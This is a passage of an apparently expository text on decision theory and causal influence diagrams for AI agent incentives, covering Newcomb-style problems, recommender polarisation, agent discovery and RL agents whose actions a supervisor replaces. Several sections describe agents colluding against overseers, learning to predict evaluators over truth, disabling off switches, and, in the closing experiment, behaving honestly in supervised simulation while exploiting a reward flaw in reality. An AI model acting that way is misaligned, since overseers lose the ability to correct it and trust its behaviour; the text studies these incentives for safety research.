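Functional decision theorists think both older theories change the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine them giving different correct answers. Similarly, if the predictor has an accurate model of how a person decides, the person shouldn't imagine deciding differently while the prediction stays the same. The lesion is different because it contains no model of the person. A functional agent therefore takes one box and smokes.

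A thought experiment about advance commitments supports this distinction. Before the predictor examines her, a causal agent would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse a similar contract not to smoke, because it wouldn't affect her risk of cancer. So the two problems differ in some way that matters for decisions, even by causal standards. Functional decision theorists add that an agent shouldn't need a contract to do what it would have wanted to commit to.

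In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and an exact copy of it choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because its choice can't affect its twin's. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts the million in one box if she expects the person to take only that box on seeing it full.

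MacDermott and colleagues use these problems to separate two features of functional decision theory. One is updatelessness, which means that the agent chooses a whole policy without first conditioning on its observations. The other is a logical notion of cause, in which changing a policy changes it everywhere the same code runs. Combining these features in different ways gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin |
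|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, conditioning on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, agents who would take both boxes nearly always find the second one empty, and win about $11,000 on average. Those who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million average $990,010. An updateless causal agent does as well as a functional one, because the predictor examined the policy before filling the box. But the updateless causal agent defects against its twin, because changing its own policy wouldn't physically change the twin's, and the two policies are connected only under the logical notion of cause.

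The graph also shows why the predictor in the transparent version has to forecast a policy. If it forecast the actual choice, a contrary person could take one box when the million was missing and both when it was there, and every forecast would be wrong. The choice and the prediction would depend on each other, forming a cycle, which is avoided if the prediction depends on the policy instead.

A causal decision theorist can agree that it is better to be the sort of person who takes one box, but still deny that someone already standing in front of the boxes can do anything about it. Some causal theorists accept that people should commit in advance to taking one box, but would take both boxes if they had not committed. The functional view also has uncomfortable results. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone, at a cost of $1,000,000, unless the person pays $1,000, and she threatens only people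 she expects to pay. If she mistakenly threatens fewer than 0.1% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses less money on average than a policy of paying. A functional agent therefore refuses even when it has received a threat that it knows was a mistake, and it loses $1,000,000.

The theory also lacks a satisfactory account of what would be true if a fixed function gave a different output from the one it gives, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn a logical causal graph from observation and experiment. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probable substitute, since it needs only ordinary correlations between policies and outcomes.

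### How the predictor makes her predictions

Neal thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted fifty-seven years because people leave the predictor's method vague. Neal argues that someone with money and few ethical scruples could set the problem up today, because the predictor only needs to be right just over 50% of the time. It would sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict each person's choice from what earlier participants in the same category did. Ahmed, by contrast, called the problem a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face.

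Sometimes a participant can do the same. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that her box is empty before she chooses. Her category plays the same role as the craving for a cigarette. Once she knows it, her choice gives her no further evidence, and evidential and causal agents both take two boxes. The two kinds of agent really conflict only if nothing a participant knows changes the probability that the prediction is correct, given the choice.

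Neal argues that when this condition holds and the predictor relies on statistics, taking both boxes is rational, because the participant's thinking can't affect the pattern in other people's behaviour that the predictor has used. But Neal believes that the predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, as it would be on a functionalist view of the mind, participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. The simulated person's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

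Suppose a participant thinks both possibilities are equally likely and wants the real person to end up rich. Taking one box instead of two has a 50% chance of adding $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, for an average gain of $499,500. A causal agent should then take one box. So Neal defends causal decision theory in both cases, though its recommendation depends on how the predictor works.

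This makes the causal position more attractive, but it won't persuade everyone. If the predictor relies on statistics and is 90% accurate, conditioning on the choice still gives an expected payoff of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, and an evidentialist will see no reason to ignore the difference. Functional decision theorists can object that a good enough model of a person needn't be conscious. The argument also requires participants to care about money that someone else receives.

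### Where the theories agree

All three theories give the same answer when every correlation between an agent's action and the rest of the world comes from the action's own effects. Yudkowsky and Soares state this as an equation, in which V is the value of the outcome and a is an action:

E[V | a] = E[V | do(a)] = E[V | do(the agent's decision function outputs a)]

The condition fails when someone acts on a prediction of the agent, or when a hidden cause affects both the outcome and the agent's choice in a way the agent can't observe. Everitt and colleagues think this is fairly common. For example, employers try to predict whether employees are trustworthy, and a forecast only slightly better than chance is enough if the stakes are high.

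AI agents may meet such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect their code. Some AI safety proposals rely on several agents policing one another, assuming that each will find it best to report the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents with some decision theories could instead cooperate against their overseers, as the twins do in the prisoner's dilemma.

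Most decisions don't require settling this dispute. When a person chooses whether to carry an umbrella, for example, the weather doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of that choice.

The theories also agree about the clinic, where the records are misleading because the doctors gave treatment A only to the oldest patients. An evidential agent conditions on its own action, not on the doctors'. If it doesn't know the patients' ages and nothing else links its choice to them, choosing A is no evidence that a patient is old, so it expects the same recovery rate as under do(A). Similarly, under all three theories, the program that takes over the captain's ship should value sailing by what it would earn itself, not by the captain's logbook.

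## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

A causal graph can help an agent choose an action and help people predict what the agent will do. For example, the developers of a content recommender may want to know whether it will try to change its users' opinions. Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to improve their own decisions. *Agent Incentives* uses these diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems from their objectives and the causal structure of their surroundings.

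### Decisions without a mechanism

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes are the variables the agent chooses.
- Utility nodes are what the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave them.
- Structure nodes are everything else.

Arrows into a decision, called information links, come from the variables the agent observes. All other arrows represent causal influence. The diagram for the recommender is:

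```
original opinions → model of opinions → posts
original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
posts → influenced opinions
posts → clicks
```

The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The system can't observe a user's opinions directly, so it chooses posts using a model of them. Its designers want it to match posts to each user's interests, but not to make users more extreme so that their clicks become easier to predict.

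A structural causal influence model adds equations to the diagram. Every node has an independent noise term, and every node except the decision has an equation. A policy supplies the equation for the decision. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

The main results apply to diagrams with a single decision. These diagrams can represent a system that makes one prediction, or a task with many steps if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

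### Information that changes a decision

*Agent Incentives* also gives the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school:

```
race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
high school → predicted grade → accuracy
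gender → predicted grade
```

In this invented population, race affects which school a student attends, and gender has no effect on grades. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is accuracy.

A variable has value of information if the agent could get higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. Suppose that half the applicants come from school A, where 80% go on to get good grades, and half from school B, where 40% do. A model given the school predicts good grades for A and poor grades for B, and is right 70% of the time. A model not given the school predicts good grades for everyone and is right 60% of the time. The value of observing the school is therefore 10 percentage points of accuracy.

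Checking a variable for value of information on the graph means adding an arrow from it to the decision, if there isn't one already, and conditioning on the decision and everything else the agent observes. The variable can have value of information only if a path from it to a utility that the decision affects is still open, in the sense of d-separation. The path from high school through education and grade to accuracy is open. Every path from gender to accuracy is blocked, so observing gender can't improve the model's predictions, and that information link can be ignored. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, because an agent can't observe the results of its decision before making it.

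A response incentive concerns what influences the decision rather than what the agent would like to know. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision. The agent can't change its policy in response to the intervention.

Suppose that 80% of applicants from one racial group attend school A, compared with 20% from another group of the same size. Intervening on an applicant's race would sometimes change their school, and therefore their predicted grade, so the model has a response incentive on race even though it never observes race.

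To test for a response incentive graphically, we first delete every information link that fails the value of information test, which leaves what *Agent Incentives* calls the minimal reduction. We then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, but the link from gender is gone, so a response incentive is possible for race and impossible for gender.

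This matters for counterfactual fairness, a standard by which a decision is unfair if changing a person's race, for example, would have changed the decision. *Agent Incentives* proves that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are unfair in this sense. A badly designed model could still discriminate by gender, because it observes gender, but doing so wouldn't make it more accurate.

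The university could remove the response incentive on race by withholding the high school from the model.

| What the model observes | Accuracy | Response incentive on race | Value of information for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | 70% | yes | no |
| Gender only | 60% | no | yes |

In the first row, race has no value of information because the school already provides all the useful information that race could. In the second row, a model given an applicant's race could predict good grades for the first group and poor grades for the second, which would raise its accuracy from 60% to 62%. The redesigned model is fair, but if the university later gave it other data correlated with race, such as postcodes, it would have an incentive to use that data.

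A response incentive isn't always bad. For example, a safe AI system should respond to its off switch. People may also disagree about whether the effect of a sensitive attribute is unfair. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where the university rejected women more often than men. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and one researcher argued that the resulting difference was not unfair on the university's part. Applying that judgement requires separating the effects of gender along different paths.

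### Variables an agent would control

A variable has value of control if the agent could get higher expected utility by choosing that variable's mechanism as well as its own decision. The university's model would be right every time if it could give every student a good grade, so grades have value of control. A variable passes the graphical test if a directed path leads from it to a utility in the minimal reduction. Race, high school and education also pass this test.

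The model can't change any of these variables, because its prediction affects only its accuracy. An instrumental control incentive is a narrower concept that takes into account what the agent can influence. An agent can have this incentive for a variable only if a directed path from its decision to a utility passes through that variable. If the university showed its predictions to teachers, who then gave more help to the promising students, the diagram would need an arrow from predicted grade to grade. Grades would then meet this condition, and the model might gain accuracy by making self-fulfilling predictions.

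The recommender can already influence what its users think. Suppose it chooses between apolitical and political posts, and a user becomes polarised with probability 0.2 after apolitical posts and 0.7 after political ones. The table gives the probability of a click.

| | User not polarised | User polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Political posts | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The expected click rates are:

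- Apolitical posts: 0.8 · 0.55 + 0.2 · 0.75 = 0.59
- Political posts: 0.3 · 0.45 + 0.7 · 0.85 = 0.73

The optimal policy is to show political posts. To find out whether this depends on changing opinions, suppose that users see political posts but keep the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones. The click rate is then

0.8 · 0.45 + 0.2 · 0.85 = 0.53

Since 0.53 differs from 0.73, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

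The general definition uses the same comparison. Let X(d) be the value that X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, replacing X with X(d) changes the expected utility for some d, given what the agent observes. Everything else still responds to the agent's actual decision. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy can change the utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

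For the recommender, the two copies give four click rates.

| Posts the user can click on | Opinions as after apolitical posts | Opinions as after political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Political | 0.53 | 0.73 |

If users kept the opinions they have after seeing apolitical posts, whatever the recommender showed them, it would choose apolitical posts, which score 0.59 against 0.53 for political posts. Political posts are the better choice only because they polarise users.

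Users' original opinions have value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because the recommender can't change opinions they held before it showed them anything. The next table summarises the four tests.

| Concept | Question | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent benefit from observing X? | an open path from X to a utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
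| Response incentive | Would changing X change every optimal policy's decision? | a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
| Value of control | Would the agent benefit from setting X? | a directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent gain or lose utility through its influence on X? | a directed path from the decision to a utility through X |

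### Intentions and side effects

Carey compares two definitions of what it means for the recommender to polarise its users on purpose. Under the first, from earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues, an agent intends to influence a variable if a rejected option would have done at least as well as the chosen one, had its effect on that variable been the same. Apolitical posts would earn 0.69 if opinions ended up as political posts leave them, which is still less than the 0.73 that political posts earn. By this definition, the recommender intends only to get clicks, not to change opinions.

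Under Carey's alternative definition, an agent intends to influence a variable if the option it chose would have done no better than the rejected one without its effect on that variable. Without their effect on opinions, political posts would earn 0.53, less than the 0.59 that apolitical posts earn, so by this definition the recommender does intend to change opinions. The graphical test for intent is the same under both definitions, and it is also the test for an instrumental control incentive. The diagram therefore can't settle which definition is better, even though they give different answers for this recommender.

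An optimal policy can also change a variable without gaining anything from the change. Suppose political posts keep people awake, and sleep has no effect on clicks. The recommender then has no instrumental control incentive on sleep, but it harms sleep anyway. Carey calls this an impact incentive, which exists if every optimal policy moves a variable further than some threshold from where a baseline policy would leave it. An impact incentive is possible if the decision affects both the variable and a utility, even by separate paths. Looking only for instrumental control incentives would therefore miss some of the harm a recommender does.

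### What the presence or absence of a path proves

A structural model fits a diagram if each of its equations uses only the variables with arrows into that node. *Agent Incentives* proves that all four tests are sound and complete for a single decision:

- A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model that fits the diagram has that incentive.
- A test is complete if, whenever it doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model that fits the diagram has it.

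The proof for instrumental control is the simplest. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, then either the decision can't change X, or X can't change the utility. In both cases, replacing X with the value it would have had under another decision doesn't change the utility, so the criterion is sound.

To prove completeness, we can build a model for any diagram that has such a path. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1. Giving X the value it would have had under the decision 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so the incentive exists in this model.

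Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. Several researchers had already shown that the test was sound. But an open path means only that the variable and the utility can depend on each other, and that dependence may be useless to the agent. For example, good weather might raise a shop's profit by the same amount whatever the owner orders. *Agent Incentives* constructs a model in which the agent needs the information, and claims the first correct proof. An attempt from 1999 had conditioned on all the agent's observations, including the one being tested. Taken literally, its test would wrongly imply that the high school in the university example has no value of information.

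Soundness means that if the recommender's diagram had no arrow from posts to opinions, its developers could be sure it had no incentive to manipulate opinions, whatever the click rates were. Completeness means only that the incentive is possible when the arrow is present. If political posts had a click rate of 0.85 for all users, polarised or not, the diagram would be the same. The recommender would still choose political posts, and they would still polarise people, but it would gain nothing from the polarisation.

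Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often the incentive exists when the diagram allows it. In the similar case of d-separation, variables connected by an open path are known to be dependent in almost all models. A corresponding result for incentives would make these diagrams much more informative.

The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. If political posts polarised users with probability 0.21 instead of 0.7, they would earn about 0.53, and the recommender would choose apolitical posts, which earn 0.59. Opinions would still have an instrumental control incentive, since apolitical posts would earn 0.592 if users had the opinions that political posts produce. Probably nobody would worry about a difference of 0.002, but the diagram marks it the same way as the original difference of 0.20. The developers would need to estimate the click rates to tell the two apart.

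### Two diagrams with the same probabilities

An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows that most of these conclusions depend on the causal direction of the arrows. It presents two pairs of diagrams. The diagrams in each pair give the same probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives.

The recommender can illustrate the first pair. Suppose that political posts always polarise users, apolitical posts never do, and only polarised users click. The true diagram is

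```
posts → opinions → clicks
```

Someone could instead draw the arrow to clicks from posts:

```
posts → opinions
posts → clicks
```

In both diagrams, political posts always come with polarised users and clicks, so the recommender's logs can't be used to tell which diagram is correct. Opinions have an instrumental control incentive only in the first diagram, while polarisation is a side effect in the second. If the first is correct, a developer who relied on the second would wrongly conclude that the recommender gains nothing by changing opinions. The developer could find the mistake only by changing users' opinions through something other than the recommended posts and checking whether their clicks changed too.

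In the second pair, one arrow points the wrong way. Imagine that an off switch turns on a light, and that a robot earns utility by stopping exactly when the light is on. The robot sees only the light:

```
switch → light → robot's decision
```

If people press the switch half the time, a diagram with the arrow from the light to the switch gives the same probabilities. But it has no directed path from the switch to the robot's decision, so it implies that pressing the switch wouldn't stop the robot. The true diagram allows a response incentive on the switch. The reversed barometer graph has the same problem, but here the mistake concerns what an agent will do.

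Heckerman and Shachter's weaker standard for a causal influence diagram doesn't rule out either mistake, because it requires every variable that the decision affects to be a descendant of the decision, which is true of all four diagrams. Value of information doesn't need causal arrows, because it depends only on which variables carry information about which others. Everitt and colleagues conclude that most types of incentive can't be inferred without a causal model, though they leave open exactly which ones strictly require it.

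### Applying the tests to a real system

Developers have to know the diagram before they can use it. *Agent Incentives* replies that many of the arrows follow from design choices. The developers of a recommender, for example, choose what it observes and what it gets rewarded for. But whether political posts polarise people is a fact about users, which developers can't learn from the design.

Carey describes two other situations in which the tests are of little use. With enough experimental data, developers could measure whether a system is fair and wouldn't need a diagram. If the causal relationships depend on earlier events, no fixed diagram describes the system, so a branching tree of possible events may be a better model.

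The tests also concern optimal policies, which real systems may never reach. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power, the learning algorithm and the way a system interacts with its environment also shape its behaviour. Carey argues that the concepts fit AI systems better than people, because developers train AI systems on explicit objectives. This reply is reasonable for a system trained thoroughly in the setting where people use it. But a recommender that never showed political posts during training might not discover how many clicks they bring.

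Another limit is the restriction to one decision. When there are several, whether an incentive exists at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. An agent sets the first wheel and then the second. It has an instrumental control incentive on the second wheel if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because then nothing it does with the second wheel matters.

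For this reason, Carey defines four versions of each incentive. An incentive may exist at a decision under every policy for the other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. The single-decision test can still rule out all four. To apply it, one treats the other decisions as ordinary variables and checks for the path. If the path is absent, no policy for the other decisions can create the incentive.

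The result for value of information is more exact. Carey reports that in 2022 van Merwijk and colleagues found a complete test for agents with sufficient recall, meaning agents that never forget anything they still need for a later decision. A diagram may not meet this condition if it has two decisions and neither is made with knowledge of the other. Carey's thesis proves that information can matter in many such diagrams, but no complete test for them exists yet.

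### When other agents adapt

The analysis is harder when several agents respond to one another. Analysing one decision at a time with the other agents' policies held fixed can mislead because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, those policies may change in response to the differences that the definitions are about. For example, a card player who learns that her opponent can see her cards may play more cautiously, and the extra information may leave the opponent worse off. The single-agent definition of value of information misses this because it adds the observation while leaving everyone else's behaviour unchanged. One safeguard is to use the single-decision test only if no other mechanism adapts to the change in question.

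Results can also depend on which part of a system we treat as the agent. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic scores each action by the reward it predicts, and an actor chooses the action with the highest score. Carey compares two diagrams of a similar system. If the whole system is an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on a path from the action to the reward, so it can have an instrumental control incentive. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest score, the next state doesn't affect its utility, and the incentive disappears. The physical system is the same in both cases and may be equally harmful, so a developer could get a reassuring answer by drawing the agent too narrowly.

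### Agents that act repeatedly and forget

Researchers have continued to adapt these models. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend them to agents that act repeatedly and have limited memory. They first define a structural causal decision model, which differs from a structural causal influence model in two main ways:

- It can restrict the available actions. For example, a consumer can't spend more money than they have.
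- Some variables can have neither an equation nor a probability distribution. They serve as inputs, to which one can attach the outputs of another model.

Suppose a consumer decides how much to spend this year and next year. A model of this year outputs savings, which a model of next year takes as input. Because only savings connect the two years, we can find the best plan for next year at each level of savings, then use the results to choose this year's spending.

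This can save a lot of computation. With 1,000 possible policies for each year, a simple search would compare 1,000,000 combinations. If there are ten possible levels of savings, solving next year first requires only 10 · 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 comparisons.

The method works if d-separation shows that nothing else about this year matters for next year, given next year's decision and what the consumer then observes. If high spending this year makes the same spending less enjoyable next year, the connection between the two models must include this year's spending as well as savings.

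A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over many periods, with a discount variable for how much the future counts. Benthall and Lujan compare it with a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. In the standard analysis, the agent combines all its past observations into an up-to-date belief, whereas in the new model memory is a variable like any other. In one example, the agent chooses how accurately to remember its observations, and better memory costs more, as data storage does for a company. The models describe only a single agent so far, and the paper concentrates on building and solving them, not on new tests for incentives.

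### Training an agent to report what it knows

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams for a problem in AI safety called eliciting latent knowledge: how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. In their example of a system that answers questions about the weather, sunshine affects the station's measurements, but neither the system nor the developers observe it:

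```
sunshine → measurements → answer → reward
question → answer
```

(The drawing leaves out the arrows that run directly from the question and the measurements to the reward.)

The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers don't observe sunshine and so can't check answers against it. They can reward only answers they judge correct.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An honest agent can be wrong. But under suitable conditions, an agent with enough capability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers might seem a good way to train an honest agent.

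But another policy can earn the same reward. Suppose a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer checks its judgements. During training, the engineer makes no mistakes. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but if the code later contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice, only the second would call it correct. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator.

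They prove two results about agents that adapt optimally to every change in their environment:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method has no preference between agents that are equally capable on the training data.

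The second result shows only that good behaviour in training can't rule out a dishonest agent, not that training will produce one. It leaves open methods that favour some agents over others, for example by examining an agent's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest such methods for future research. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

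## Detecting agents and redesigning their objectives

To draw an incentive diagram, someone has to mark one node as a decision and another as a utility. In the actor-critic example, a developer could make the incentive disappear from the diagram by marking the wrong part of the system. A researcher can replace some of this judgement with experiments that change how the system's surroundings work and check whether its behaviour changes too. The same approach can show how an agent responds to being overruled, and whether a new objective has removed an unwanted incentive.

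### A test for agency

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

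Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is otherwise the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

```
D → X → U
```

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70. The next table shows what happens if a researcher changes the ice or the placement of the cheese and the mouse learns about the change.

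| Change | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left (0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (0.75) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The procedure uses a mechanised causal graph, which has nodes for the ice, the placement of the cheese and the mouse's policy. It has three steps:

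1. Change one mechanism, hold the rest fixed, and see which others respond. The policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so each gets an arrow into the policy.
2. Repeat the test after cutting a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means to an end. U has no effects in the graph to cut off, so the policy still adapts to the placement of the cheese.
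3. Repeat the test after cutting the choice off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops adapting to the cheese. It had therefore been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it passes the last two tests. The only terminal arrow here runs from the mechanism of U to the policy, so U is a utility and D is a decision. When there are several decisions and utilities, those connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

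The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, so the researcher can alter the ice on every trial and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles. Altering it on a single trial would reveal nothing about the policy, because the mouse adapts only to earlier trials.

### Thermostats and trained policies

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a thermostat as pursuing its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

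They reach the same conclusion about most reinforcement learning systems. A policy that no longer learns won't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, but training with the changed effects would have produced a different policy. To test such a system, developers would have to retrain it after each change, which could be very expensive for a large model.

In the comments on Kenton's 2022 forum post about the paper, Everitt extends this reasoning to a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He suggests the term "proper agents" for agents, such as people, that can adapt without repeating the process that created them.

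### Where the test misleads

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way. The researcher must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way, and only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. The last assumption concerns how decisions and utilities connect, and breaking it leads to two kinds of error:

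- If a human and a robot share the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent.
- If an agent's action affects its utility only by changing another agent's policy, the procedure doesn't recognise the first agent at all.

The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Without a node for the cheese, the researcher would conclude that the mouse wants to be in a particular square. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that in some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels make sense only relative to a choice of variables.

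Carey objects, in the same forum discussion, that someone must first sort the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. It isn't clear, for example, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of its effect on the queen. Carey concludes that the definition does more to show how hard agents are to identify than to help identify them in practice. Everitt replies that repeated trials provide a natural way to sort the variables, and that the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts. The second reply describes the work's value fairly, but in making it Everitt concedes much of Carey's point.

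The number of experiments is another obstacle. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the basic version of the procedure compares them at every setting of the others. With six two-valued variables, each pair has 16 such settings, but with twenty it has more than 260,000. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist, though these usually need further assumptions.

The test can correct a diagram even as a thought experiment. If a diagram of an actor-critic system shows the critic as the only agent, it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised this case as a reason to distrust incentive diagrams. In such a system, the critic changes its scores if the world responds differently to actions, and the actor changes its choices if the scores change. The procedure therefore identifies both as agents, so the single-agent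 tests don't apply unless a coarser diagram treats the system as one agent.

The test also shows where modularity fails. The mouse changes its policy when it learns that the ice has changed, so one mechanism can't change while all the others stay the same. Kenton and colleagues warn that methods assuming independent mechanisms may be unsuitable for data that agents help produce, such as data about societies.

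*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of "functional agency" on the definition but does not use the procedure. It also requires that a system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. This requirement concerns what the system contains, whereas the mouse experiment examines only behaviour.

### When something replaces the agent's action

When a self-driving car is about to leave the road, a supervisor may take the wheel, so the car does something other than what its policy selected. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ask what an agent learns in such conditions.

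Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Langlois and Everitt add one more function:

P_A(a | π, s)

A modified-action Markov decision process specifies the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary decision process, this probability equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy selects a. In a modified-action process, it can take any value and can depend on the whole policy, so the process can represent a worn motor, a restriction on dangerous actions, or a supervisor who inspects the policy.

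An agent might try to avoid having its actions replaced. It could steer towards states where replacement is less likely, for example by disabling its off switch. It could also change its policy to avoid triggering the replacement, for example by behaving well only when a supervisor is testing it.

Whether it learns to do either depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

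Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the immediate reward, γ is the weight on the future, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The equation doesn't contain P_A. It gives the value of a if a really takes place, and assumes that the best next action will take place too. Q-learning therefore arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever replaced an action.

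The Sarsa algorithm uses the value of one particular next action instead of the highest value among the possible next actions. When a supervisor intervenes, that action could be the one the policy selected or the one that took place. Langlois and Everitt call these versions virtual and empirical Sarsa, respectively. They also consider evolution strategies, which try whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

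| Algorithm | Replacement of the current action | Replacement of later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | ignores | ignores |
| Virtual Sarsa | ignores | ignores |
| Empirical Sarsa | ignores | adapts |
| Evolution strategies | adapts | adapts |

Virtual Sarsa ignores replacement even though it is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently following. This rules out earlier researchers' suspicion that the difference lay between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones, such as Q-learning.

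Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to these results if they store a separate value for every state and action and every action keeps occurring in every state during training. A supervisor who always blocks a particular action would violate the second condition. Empirical Sarsa also requires its equations to have a solution, and sometimes none exists.

### Experiments with a supervisor

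In one experiment, an agent chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

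The last column of the table follows from these rewards.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | 0.9 · (−3) + 0.1 · 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 0 = 2.7 |

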